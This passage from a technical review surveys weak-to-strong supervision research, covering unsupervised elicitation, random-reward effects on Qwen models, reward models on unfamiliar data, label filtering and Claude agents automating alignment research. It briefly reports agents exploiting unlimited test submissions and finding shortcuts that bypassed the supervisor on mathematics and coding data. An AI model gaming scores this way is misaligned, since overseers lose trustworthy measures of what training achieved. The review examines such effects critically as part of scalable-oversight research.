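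The original comparison used about 2,000 training examples. Shrivastava and colleagues found that with about 30,000, correct labels regained their advantage, and fine-tuning on them improved performance more than the unsupervised methods did. They suggest that in larger training runs the model learns something new from correct labels, which it cannot do from its own labels. They also warn that leakage may have helped ICM on the test of misconceptions, and they could not rerun ICM themselves because of reproducibility problems.

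*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that the search for coherent labels is unsupervised, but that the method is semi-supervised if one counts the whole training pipeline. Pretraining leakage therefore also affects the comparison with human oversight, because the model can recover an idea such as harmlessness from what it has read people write about it.

### A reward model without human labels

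The researchers tested ICM on reward modeling, where weak labels had done worst in 2023. They used 5,000 pairs of responses and one criterion, whether one response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They trained reward models on ICM's labels and on production-quality human labels for the same pairs, then tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

The reward model built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better with ICM's labels than with human ones. The one built on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on average with ICM's labels, although its accuracy with them was 79%, compared with 69% for Haiku. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models were close to guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Human supervision therefore added something that the stronger model's own labels did not.

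The researchers also trained a Sonnet assistant by reinforcement learning against each reward model. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This evidence is indirect because the scores came from another reward model, but the experiment includes the reinforcement learning step that OpenAI left out.

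These results weaken one explanation for the low PGRs in 2023, namely that pretrained models don't prominently represent what people prefer. But the models, data and task descriptions differ. OpenAI's reward models received only the conversation and a response, so they had to learn what to look for entirely from the labels, whereas ICM's prompt stated the criterion.

### Random rewards and Qwen models

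Reinforcement learning needs its own control because training can improve a model even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on 500 MATH problems.

| A solution gets a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
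| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer is the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers may help because many of those answers come from mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards are harder to explain, because good and bad solutions get the same expected reward after GRPO subtracts the group's average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token at 1% reaches its upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%. On average, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced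 a reliable gain.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already included Python code in 65% of its solutions, even though it could not run code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

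A prompt could bring out the same habit. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless text, unrelated to the task, improved on the default prompt by 19.4 points, a gain almost as large as that from random rewards.

The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Similarly, two published methods that need very few labels or none worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

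Researchers disagree about what the rewards bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to data contamination (test problems in the pretraining data), and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes random rewards as activating memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, reports training on data believed not to overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with memorization. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

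Some of the gains may also have been available without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. Better prompts, answer formats and sampling settings would have closed part of the gap.

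### Reasoning studies that depend on Qwen

This matters for weak-to-strong reasoning because many of the studies use Qwen students. Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models throughout, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, and two of Feng and colleagues' three main students were Qwen3 models. But the finding that a weak model's solutions can help does not depend on Qwen alone. Yang and colleagues used a Llama 2 student, Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 and DeepSeek models, and Bansal and colleagues used Gemma.

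Yuan and colleagues' main student was apparently the same model that Shao and colleagues used, but Yuan and colleagues measured its starting accuracy on 500 MATH problems at 60.2%, nearly 11 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Training on all of the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor's solutions raised its accuracy to 71.2%, while random rewards raised the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' model to 70.8%.

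The two experiments used different training methods and test settings, so this near-tie doesn't prove that the weak solutions were worthless. But it means that a score of about 71% is not enough to show that this student learned anything from its supervisor. Yuan and colleagues' finding that solutions with wrong answers gave most of the benefit also supports this conclusion. Their 79.0% is well above the score with random rewards, but reaching it required the correct-answer filter.

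The concern is probably smaller for Feng and colleagues, whose students already reasoned well before the transfer. Shao and colleagues found that models that had already undergone reinforcement learning improved very little with almost any reward. It would still be worthwhile to shuffle the order of the small model's token rewards and test whether the student improves anyway.

### Weak labels only where the student is unsure

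If a student can already answer many questions, it may not need weak labels for all of them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. The training data for this are the answers that the student, Qwen-14B, gave to science questions from the ARC dataset, each marked right or wrong. On the actual task, the student trains on its own label if its predicted chance of knowing the answer is above 80%, and on the supervisor's label otherwise.

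The method also adjusts each weak label slightly toward the labels of similar questions, giving the original label a weight of 0.9. A weak label of 0.3 whose neighbors average 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.35. The PGRs on three yes-or-no tasks were:

| Supervisor and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naive fine-tuning | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
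| GPT-2, selective labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, naive fine-tuning | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective labels | 71% | 41% | 45% |

Choosing between labels accounts for much of the gain. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, PGR on CosmosQA fell from 45% to 21% without the "do I know this?" predictor, and to 30% when the researchers trained the predictor but did not use it to select labels. The second comparison isolates the effect of label selection because the student gets the same extra training on ARC's correct answers in both cases.

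Those correct answers still make this a looser test than the 2023 experiment. The predictor must also work on tasks unlike the ones it learned from. After training on ARC, it scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on CosmosQA, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It scored only 48% on grade-school mathematics, so it would not help in deciding when to trust the student's mathematics.

The study doesn't include a student trained only on its own labels, and its main comparison leaves out a student that was prompted but not trained. It does show that the supervisor mattered. Replacing GPT-2 with the more accurate Qwen-1.8B raised the selectively trained student from 83.3% to 90.6% on SciQ and from 68.6% to 83.4% on BoolQ. In the CLIP experiments, however, the supervisor's accuracy made little difference.

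### What a supervisor can add without adding skill

A supervisor that teaches the student no new skill may still be needed to specify which of the many things the student knows is wanted. This was the original idea behind elicitation. A successful control is compatible with it, because it shows only that the student could identify the task without help.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to make such identification impossible. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM performed at chance. A small model trained on this preference could probably label new pairs well, and a student trained on those labels would succeed almost entirely because of them.

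In that example, people could add the preference to the prompt, but stating the goal in words doesn't always work. Canavan and colleagues tested tasks where another feature was more prominent than the one they asked for. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. When the prompt for a mathematics problem included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation, a less prominent feature, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

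These failures support using a supervisor, but they don't show that a weak one would be enough. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and weak labels can also point to the wrong feature. If a supervisor tends to mistake popular claims for true ones, its labels fit both "true" and "popular", and the student may learn whichever is more prominent. In the ICM paper, people are likewise expected to write the principles that a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

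### Controls for a convincing study

A study that credits the weak supervisor should compare its student with the following alternatives, using the same items and equal effort in choosing settings:

| Control | What a score as high as the student's would mean |
|---|---|
| Untrained student with a well-tested prompt and answer format | Training was unnecessary |
| Untrained student with a few examples, labeled at random or by the supervisor | The format, or a handful of weak labels, was enough |
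| Student trained on its own labels or most common answers | The supervisor's labels were unnecessary |
| Student trained on shuffled labels or random rewards | The training process brought out the ability |
| Students of supervisors with clearly different accuracies | The supervisor's quality made little difference |
| Student trained on correct labels with random errors, as accurate as the weak ones | The pattern of the supervisor's errors did not matter |

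The study should repeat these comparisons in at least two model families, since a random reward can look like good supervision in one and useless in another. Alongside PGR, it should report how much of the gap above the best unsupervised control the student closed:

(student score − best control score) / (ceiling score − best control score)

It should also include at least one task like the sun poems, where the student cannot guess the goal from the description. The unsupervised controls should fail on that task, and a student that succeeds with weak labels must have learned the goal from them.

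## Tests on new data, new tasks and production training

A student could pass all of those controls on one dataset and still do badly on another. People won't be able to label every situation, so weak supervision helps with oversight only if its benefits extend to data and tasks that the labels don't cover. Reward models trained on one set of preferences usually keep their lead over the supervisor on another set, though both become much less accurate. Image classifiers lose most of their lead when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In the hardest test so far, Anthropic tried a training method that had worked well on small open models on a Claude model and found no significant improvement.

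### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on preference datasets that the models had not trained on. They used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, a small supervisor trained on the original labels for one half, then gave soft preferences for the other half, which were used to train the student. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised another with 8 billion. The researchers then tested each student on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, for a total of 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on unfamiliar data.

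The datasets differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference causes a poor result. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the judgments in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 instead of people.

Le and colleagues report three measures besides PGR:

- The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they both learned from.
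- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither of them learned from.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to its supervisor, on the original dataset.

In SEAM, one of the methods compared, the strong model writes reasons for each preference and the weak model makes the final choice. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.72.

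The accuracies for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 show what usually happens with naive fine-tuning:

| Tested on | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |

The student and its supervisor both lose 21 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful, while the ceiling model, trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels, loses 18. On average, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new dataset's correct labels would beat the naive student by 6.37 points. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of those points to the change of dataset and only 1.15 to the weak labels.

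The paper concludes that success on familiar data can hide fragility. This is right about accuracy but less true of the student's lead over its supervisor. In the paper's results, naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data, by an average of 2.4 points, and in 9 of 12 tests on familiar data, by an average of 1.2. However, the raw gain on familiar data does not predict the gain on unfamiliar data. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.09 points over its supervisor on that dataset and nothing on RAIL, while the Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback did slightly worse than its supervisor on that dataset and 3.61 points better on HelpSteer3.

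### PGR when the gap nearly disappears

The supervisors in this experiment were almost as good as the ceiling models. The widest gap on familiar data was 5.3 points, and several were below 1 point, which produced some absurd PGRs. With PKU-SafeRLHF as the dataset, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and a student trained with the confidence loss 89.20%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 1,537.5%

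The test has 1,222 pairs, so the gap in the PGR's denominator is one pair. If the ceiling model had got two fewer pairs right, the PGR would have been roughly −1,500%, even with the same student.

The same thing happened in the other direction on Anthropic Helpful, where the Qwen supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling model 71.31% and the SEAM student 67.63%, for a PGR of −3.42 / 0.26, or −1,315.4%. The student did do worse than its supervisor, by about 80 of 2,332 pairs, but the PGR makes this moderate loss look catastrophic. With a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, the same loss would give a PGR of −34%.

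A PGR is less reliable when the gap is small relative to the noise in the scores. If the true gap is g and the measured ceiling is too high by e, the measured PGR equals the true one multiplied by g / (g + e). The ceiling accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Overestimating the ceiling by that amount multiplies the PGR by 0.98 (20 / 20.42) when the true gap is 20 points, but by 0.16 (0.08 / 0.50) when it is 0.08 points. Studies with narrow gaps should therefore report gains in percentage points, as Le and colleagues do alongside PGR.

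### Anchoring to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset's weak labels displaces general features that the student acquired in pretraining. Their remedy, called Representation Anchoring or ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training and penalizes the student for drifting away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ · (drift on response A + drift on response B)

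The preference loss is the usual one for soft preferences. The drift on a response is the average squared difference between the numbers in the two copies' final layers, over all the response's tokens. If the frozen copy has 0.5 and −1.0 for some token and the student has 0.7 and −0.6, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The weight λ is 0.0001. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer with this method.

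The next table shows how many points, on average, each kind of student scores below an 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. The last column shows how much of the shortfall on unfamiliar data comes from the weak labels.

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
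| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Anchoring removes most of the small loss that weak labels cause, but it does little to reduce the 5.22-point loss from changing datasets.

In the published scores, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons: 10 of 12 for raw gain, 13 of 24 for out-of-distribution gain and 18 of 24 for net transfer. No anchored student fell below its supervisor on familiar data, so its net transfer score always equals its out-of-distribution gain, and the 60 comparisons include each of those results twice.

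The clearest failure is the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It scored 56.82%, below its supervisor's 59.43% and the lowest of the four methods. Its net transfer score of −2.61 still counts among the 41 successes, because the other three students had fallen below the supervisor on HelpSteer3 and the score subtracts that loss. Someone who only needed a reward model for the unfamiliar data would still choose SEAM, which reached 67.63%. The ceiling model also scored below the supervisor, at 58.40%, so weak labels are not the main cause. HelpSteer3 seems to prepare this model poorly for Anthropic Helpful, regardless of who supplies the labels.

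Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit drift, and it provides part of anchoring's benefit. With the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 3.80 points and the gain on UltraFeedback from 4.80 to 6.26. A penalty on changes to the model's weights gave gains of 4.16 and 9.03, and anchoring gave 8.19 and 7.93. This setting favors anchoring, because the researchers chose λ there and anchoring's advantage over naive fine-tuning on Anthropic Helpful was the largest of all 24 tests. They tried only three values of λ, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller value might do better.

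A small follow-up test comes closer to how developers use reward models. Each Llama student chose among four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, so random choice would find the best one about a quarter of the time. Students trained on HelpSteer3 chose the best response 45.2% of the time after naive fine-tuning and 48.9% with anchoring. The four responses were fixed in advance, so the test still doesn't show what would happen if an assistant were trained to maximize the student's scores.

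### Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

In Le and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor labels data like the data it was trained on, and the student encounters something new afterward. Jeon and colleagues studied the case in which the supervisor itself has to label unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist used to one type of scan has to interpret images from a different machine. They trained each supervisor on one dataset and had it label another, then trained and tested the student on that second dataset. The results below include their own method, RAVEN, with three supervisors.

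| Data the supervisor had to label | Supervisor | Naive student | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (no shift) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| iWildCam: wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17: tissue images from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW: satellite images from other years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
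| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| US medical exams, after training on Indian ones | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Harmlessness preferences, after training on helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Preferences for human-like chat, after training on summaries | 57.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 83.0% |

In the image rows, AlexNet supervises the DINO ViT-B/8, as in OpenAI's experiments. On the reviews, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervises an 8-billion-parameter one, and on the exams, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervises Meditron-70B, a medical model. In the two preference rows, the same small Qwen model supervises a 7-billion-parameter one through DPO, and the scores are win rates judged by GPT-4o.

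Naive students recovered about 61% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on ordinary ImageNet photographs but averaged only 1.8% on the three shifted datasets. Part of this drop may come from the size of the gap rather than the unfamiliarity of the images. The gap is 20 points on ImageNet and between 31 and 51 on the others, and Liu and Alahi found that PGR falls as the gap widens even when the images stay the same.

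Jeon and colleagues averaged two versions of the experiment to find that students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 corruptions. PGR was negative for 6 corruptions with the standard AlexNet and for 14 with AlexNets whose final layer they had retrained. Most of the negative values are within 5 points of zero, and many come from pictures so badly degraded that AlexNet classified fewer than one in eight correctly. The students mostly failed to improve on very poor labels and seldom did much worse than them.

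On text, the evidence that unfamiliar data hurts is weaker. Naive PGR on the Amazon reviews fell from 31% to 11% for the Llama pair when the reviewers were new. The small Qwen supervisor scored 25.7% on the US exams, about chance for four options, so it had almost no knowledge to teach its student. In the harmlessness test, PGR was 22% with a supervisor trained on helpfulness preferences and 23% with one trained on harmlessness preferences. These scores are nearly equal, but the first supervisor's students had three times as much training data, which may have made up for worse labels. Earlier preference experiments also showed that assistants can score well after training on labels that barely match people's preferences.

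RAVEN relies on the fact that several supervisors rarely do equally badly on unfamiliar data. It trains the student on a weighted average of their labels and learns the weights along the way. For a given student, the loss is

θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + θ₃C₃

where the weights θ add up to 1 and C is the cross-entropy between one supervisor's labels and the student's predictions. If the three values of C are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, equal weights give a loss of 0.9, and moving all the weight to the first supervisor would give 0.6. Each update therefore shifts weight toward the supervisor that the student already agrees with most.

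At the start, the student knows nothing about the task and agrees with one supervisor or another by accident, so RAVEN begins with equal weights and only the items on which all the supervisors agree. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the highest weight, although the student was trained without ground-truth labels. Jeon and colleagues' explanation assumes that the supervisors' average resembles the best supervisor's answers. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

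RAVEN's average PGR on images is 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for a plain average of the supervisors, which Jeon and colleagues describe as a 55% improvement. About five-sixths of the performance gap remains. In the main experiments, the supervisors differ only in their random starting point, so they are a poor substitute for a panel of human experts. Supervisors trained on different camera sites, hospitals or years are a better substitute, and with those RAVEN's PGR was 10.5%, compared with −2.1% for naive fine-tuning on a single supervisor's labels.

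### Trust functions on new questions

If a supervisor is unreliable on new data, one could keep only its correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed trust functions to do this by predicting from the supervisor's internal activations which labels are correct. For chess, they trained the trust function on the same kind of puzzles it later filtered, but for general knowledge and mathematics, they trained it on one dataset and used it on others.

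The general-knowledge filter was trained on labeled questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then scored a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on five other tests. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

| Questions | AUC | Correct answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
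| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.998 | 99.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.997 | 99.6% |
| SciQ | 0.851 | 98.0% |
| SocialIQA | 0.761 | 90.5% |

The first three results are suspiciously good. Filters trained on the five tests' own questions reached an average AUC of only 0.817, and a filter rarely works better on unfamiliar data than on the kind it was trained on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the size of MMLU's training data, which they put at about 100,000 questions. But MMLU itself has only about 16,000. The larger number matches an auxiliary training set that MMLU's makers assembled from older tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that set, the filter's training data probably included the correct answers to many of the questions it later judged. SciQ and SocialIQA would then be the fairer tests, and the filter still worked on both, though less well.

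Students trained on the filtered answers did about as well as students trained on correct ones. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor that averaged 43.1% on the five tests, training on filtered answers raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score from 73.8% to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for correct labels. Naive fine-tuning reached only 74.7%, which is 12% of the way from the untrained student's score to the score with correct labels. Its PGR would be 83%, because PGR is measured from the supervisor's much lower score.

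For mathematics, the filter was trained on MATH and then judged solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The students were trained by reinforcement learning on the answers the filter trusted, then tested on AIME problems. With filtered answers from a supervisor that solved 4.3% of the AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student improved from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when trained on correct answers. However, training on the supervisor's unfiltered answers also raised the student's score to 26.0%, and Qwen models can improve even when trained with random rewards.

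The researchers therefore repeated the test with a Llama student, supervised by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This time the filter learned from grade-school problems and judged solutions to problems from MATH.

| Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MATH problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, the supervisor | 43.5% |
| Student before training | 45.8% |
| Trained on unfiltered weak answers | 43.0% |
| Trained on weak answers that the supervisor was most confident in | 41.3% |
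| Trained on weak answers that the filter trusted | 51.1% |
| Trained on correct answers | 51.7% |

This is the best evidence that a filter can carry over to new data, because nothing else in the comparison helped and the filter had learned only from easier problems. (The paper gives a recovery of 92%, but that figure starts from the supervisor's score. From the untrained student's score, like the other figures in the same comparison, it is 89%.)

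The filter does not carry over to a different kind of task. When the researchers trained it on chess and used it on multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.556, hardly better than guessing. Someone who moves a filter to a new task can't know in advance how well it will work there, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking it on a small number of correct labels. If a share r of the n trusted labels in the check is wrong, then the true share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

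r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

With 4% errors among 500 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%. The guarantee holds for a single cutoff chosen in advance and weakens if many are tried. In a demonstration with a target of at most 10% errors, this procedure kept 16% of the weak labels. The procedure needs correct labels for the new task, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

### Methods found by automated researchers

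Yu and colleagues trained their student only on mathematics, but it also improved greatly on science questions. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose slightly, from 26.3% to 27.0%, while plain imitation of the small expert lowered it to 25.9%. The IFBench differences are too small to show much, except that training on mathematics did not noticeably damage the student's other abilities.

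A training method is harder to transfer because it has to work again with other data and other models. The most informative attempt came from Anthropic's project with automated researchers, in which Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR on chat preferences. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test also included pairs from two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so a method already had to work on some unfamiliar data to score well.

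Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents proposed methods, trained models, shared findings in a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Over five days and 800 hours of combined work, they raised the best PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97, for about $18,000. When all nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result.

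Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail:

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Find a direction in the student's activations that reverses when the two responses swap places, favor training pairs where it agrees with the weak label, then adjust the student's weights at random and keep what makes its answers more consistent | 0.93 |
| Estimate how often the supervisor errs on each kind of pair and correct its labels accordingly | 0.78 |
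| Keep the half of the weak labels that best fit the way the student already groups the pairs | 0.75 |
| Train on the supervisor's more confident half first, then on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Have the student relabel pairs it hasn't trained on, and soften the labels it finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

Most of these methods rely heavily on what the student already knows. The first searches for the direction without supervision. It uses the weak labels only to determine which end of that direction means "better" before also using them in training. The fourth is very simple, yet it recovered three times as much as the human researchers had.

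The second method matters most here, because it is the one that went on to production training. It treats the student's own opinion, taken before any training, as a starting estimate and the weak label as evidence. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better and the supervisor prefers B. Suppose also that, on pairs like this one, the supervisor picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. By Bayes' rule, the corrected label for A is

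(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the student trains toward A despite the weak label. The method estimates the error rates from features such as the supervisor's confidence and how much the student's opinion changes with the wording of the prompt. After training the student on the corrected labels, it repeats the estimate with the student's new predictions, twice in all.

The agents could submit unlimited predictions, so the test set effectively became a validation set, and the PGR of 0.97 is the best of a great many attempts. If 100 equally good methods were each scored with a standard error of 0.05, the highest PGR would be about 0.13 too high on average. Such luck could explain the last few hundredths of the score, but not the rise from 0.23.

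### From chat preferences to mathematics, coding and Claude

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the leading methods to judging whether mathematical solutions and programs are correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

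These tasks are imperfect tests of weak supervision. When agents searched directly on the mathematics and coding data, they found ways to raise the score that bypassed the supervisor, and these also worked on the out-of-distribution tests. The two methods were developed on chat data, so they were not built around such shortcuts. But new data for the same task can share the old data's flaws, and only an entirely different task is likely to expose a method that depends on them.

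The researchers ran the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's training infrastructure. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this result as a failure of the winning method outside the lab, and Anthropic's summary also says that the trial used the most effective method. The technical account contradicts this, identifying the method as the one that corrects labels by Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. Neither account describes a production trial of the 0.97 method.

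The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 0.5 points are a change in an evaluation score, and converting it to a PGR would require the supervisor's score and the ceiling, neither of which Anthropic has published.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which showed hardly any preference on the production data when asked which of two responses was better. In the example above, suppose the student gives A a 52% chance instead of 80%. The corrected label becomes 0.32, almost the same as the 0.30 it would be if the student gave each response 50%. The method then has little to correct the supervisor with and comes close to naive fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter answer and didn't let it reason first. OpenAI had suspected that a similar difficulty caused its low PGRs in reward modeling.

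The coding failure and the production result therefore look alike. In both, the method needed the student to make useful predictions before training, which it did on the public chat data but not elsewhere. A search that rewards PGR on one dataset with one pair of models will favor methods that exploit the particulars of that combination, and a high score won't reveal this. Human researchers who tune on a single benchmark can make the same mistake, but more slowly. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the best methods on new ones. The results with Llama and Qwen students suggest varying the models too. On HelpSteer3, for example, naive fine-tuning put the Llama student 1.7 points above its supervisor and the Qwen student 3.1 points below.

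*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later followed part of this advice. Claude agents looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, and each method had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversations with an automated auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) describes a test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best fix closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

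Benchmarks measured each failure directly and no weak model supplied the labels, so this was not weak-to-strong training. The agent in the larger test also developed its fix on the large model, which avoided the step that failed in April. Wen and colleagues had warned that methods found on small models may not suit large ones, and that some approaches that fail on small models, including reinforcement learning, might work on more capable ones.

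## Experiments on error types and mathematical theory

Naive fine-tuning often recovered about half of the performance gap on yes-or-no questions but only about a tenth in reward modeling. The accuracy of the weak labels alone can't explain such differences, because two equally accurate supervisors can make very different mistakes. Experiments and theorems both suggest that the results also depend on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student can reproduce. The theorems describe this dependence exactly for simple models, but none of them yet covers long written solutions or reinforcement learning against a reward model.

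### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors to separate the effect of a supervisor's accuracy from the effect of the type of error it makes. In the simplest experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized language model's features for the science questions in SciQ. Each supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The student barely improved on its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels substantially more often than those labels were correct.

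The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was only as accurate as each supervisor's labels. Random flips don't depend on the question, so the student had no pattern of errors to copy and became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips.

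They also varied which items had errors in the full language datasets, keeping the error rate equal to a real weak model's. The errors fell on random items, on the longest or shortest questions, on the items where the ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these versions. A student can copy errors on the longest questions just by reversing its answer when the text is long, and students learned this much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

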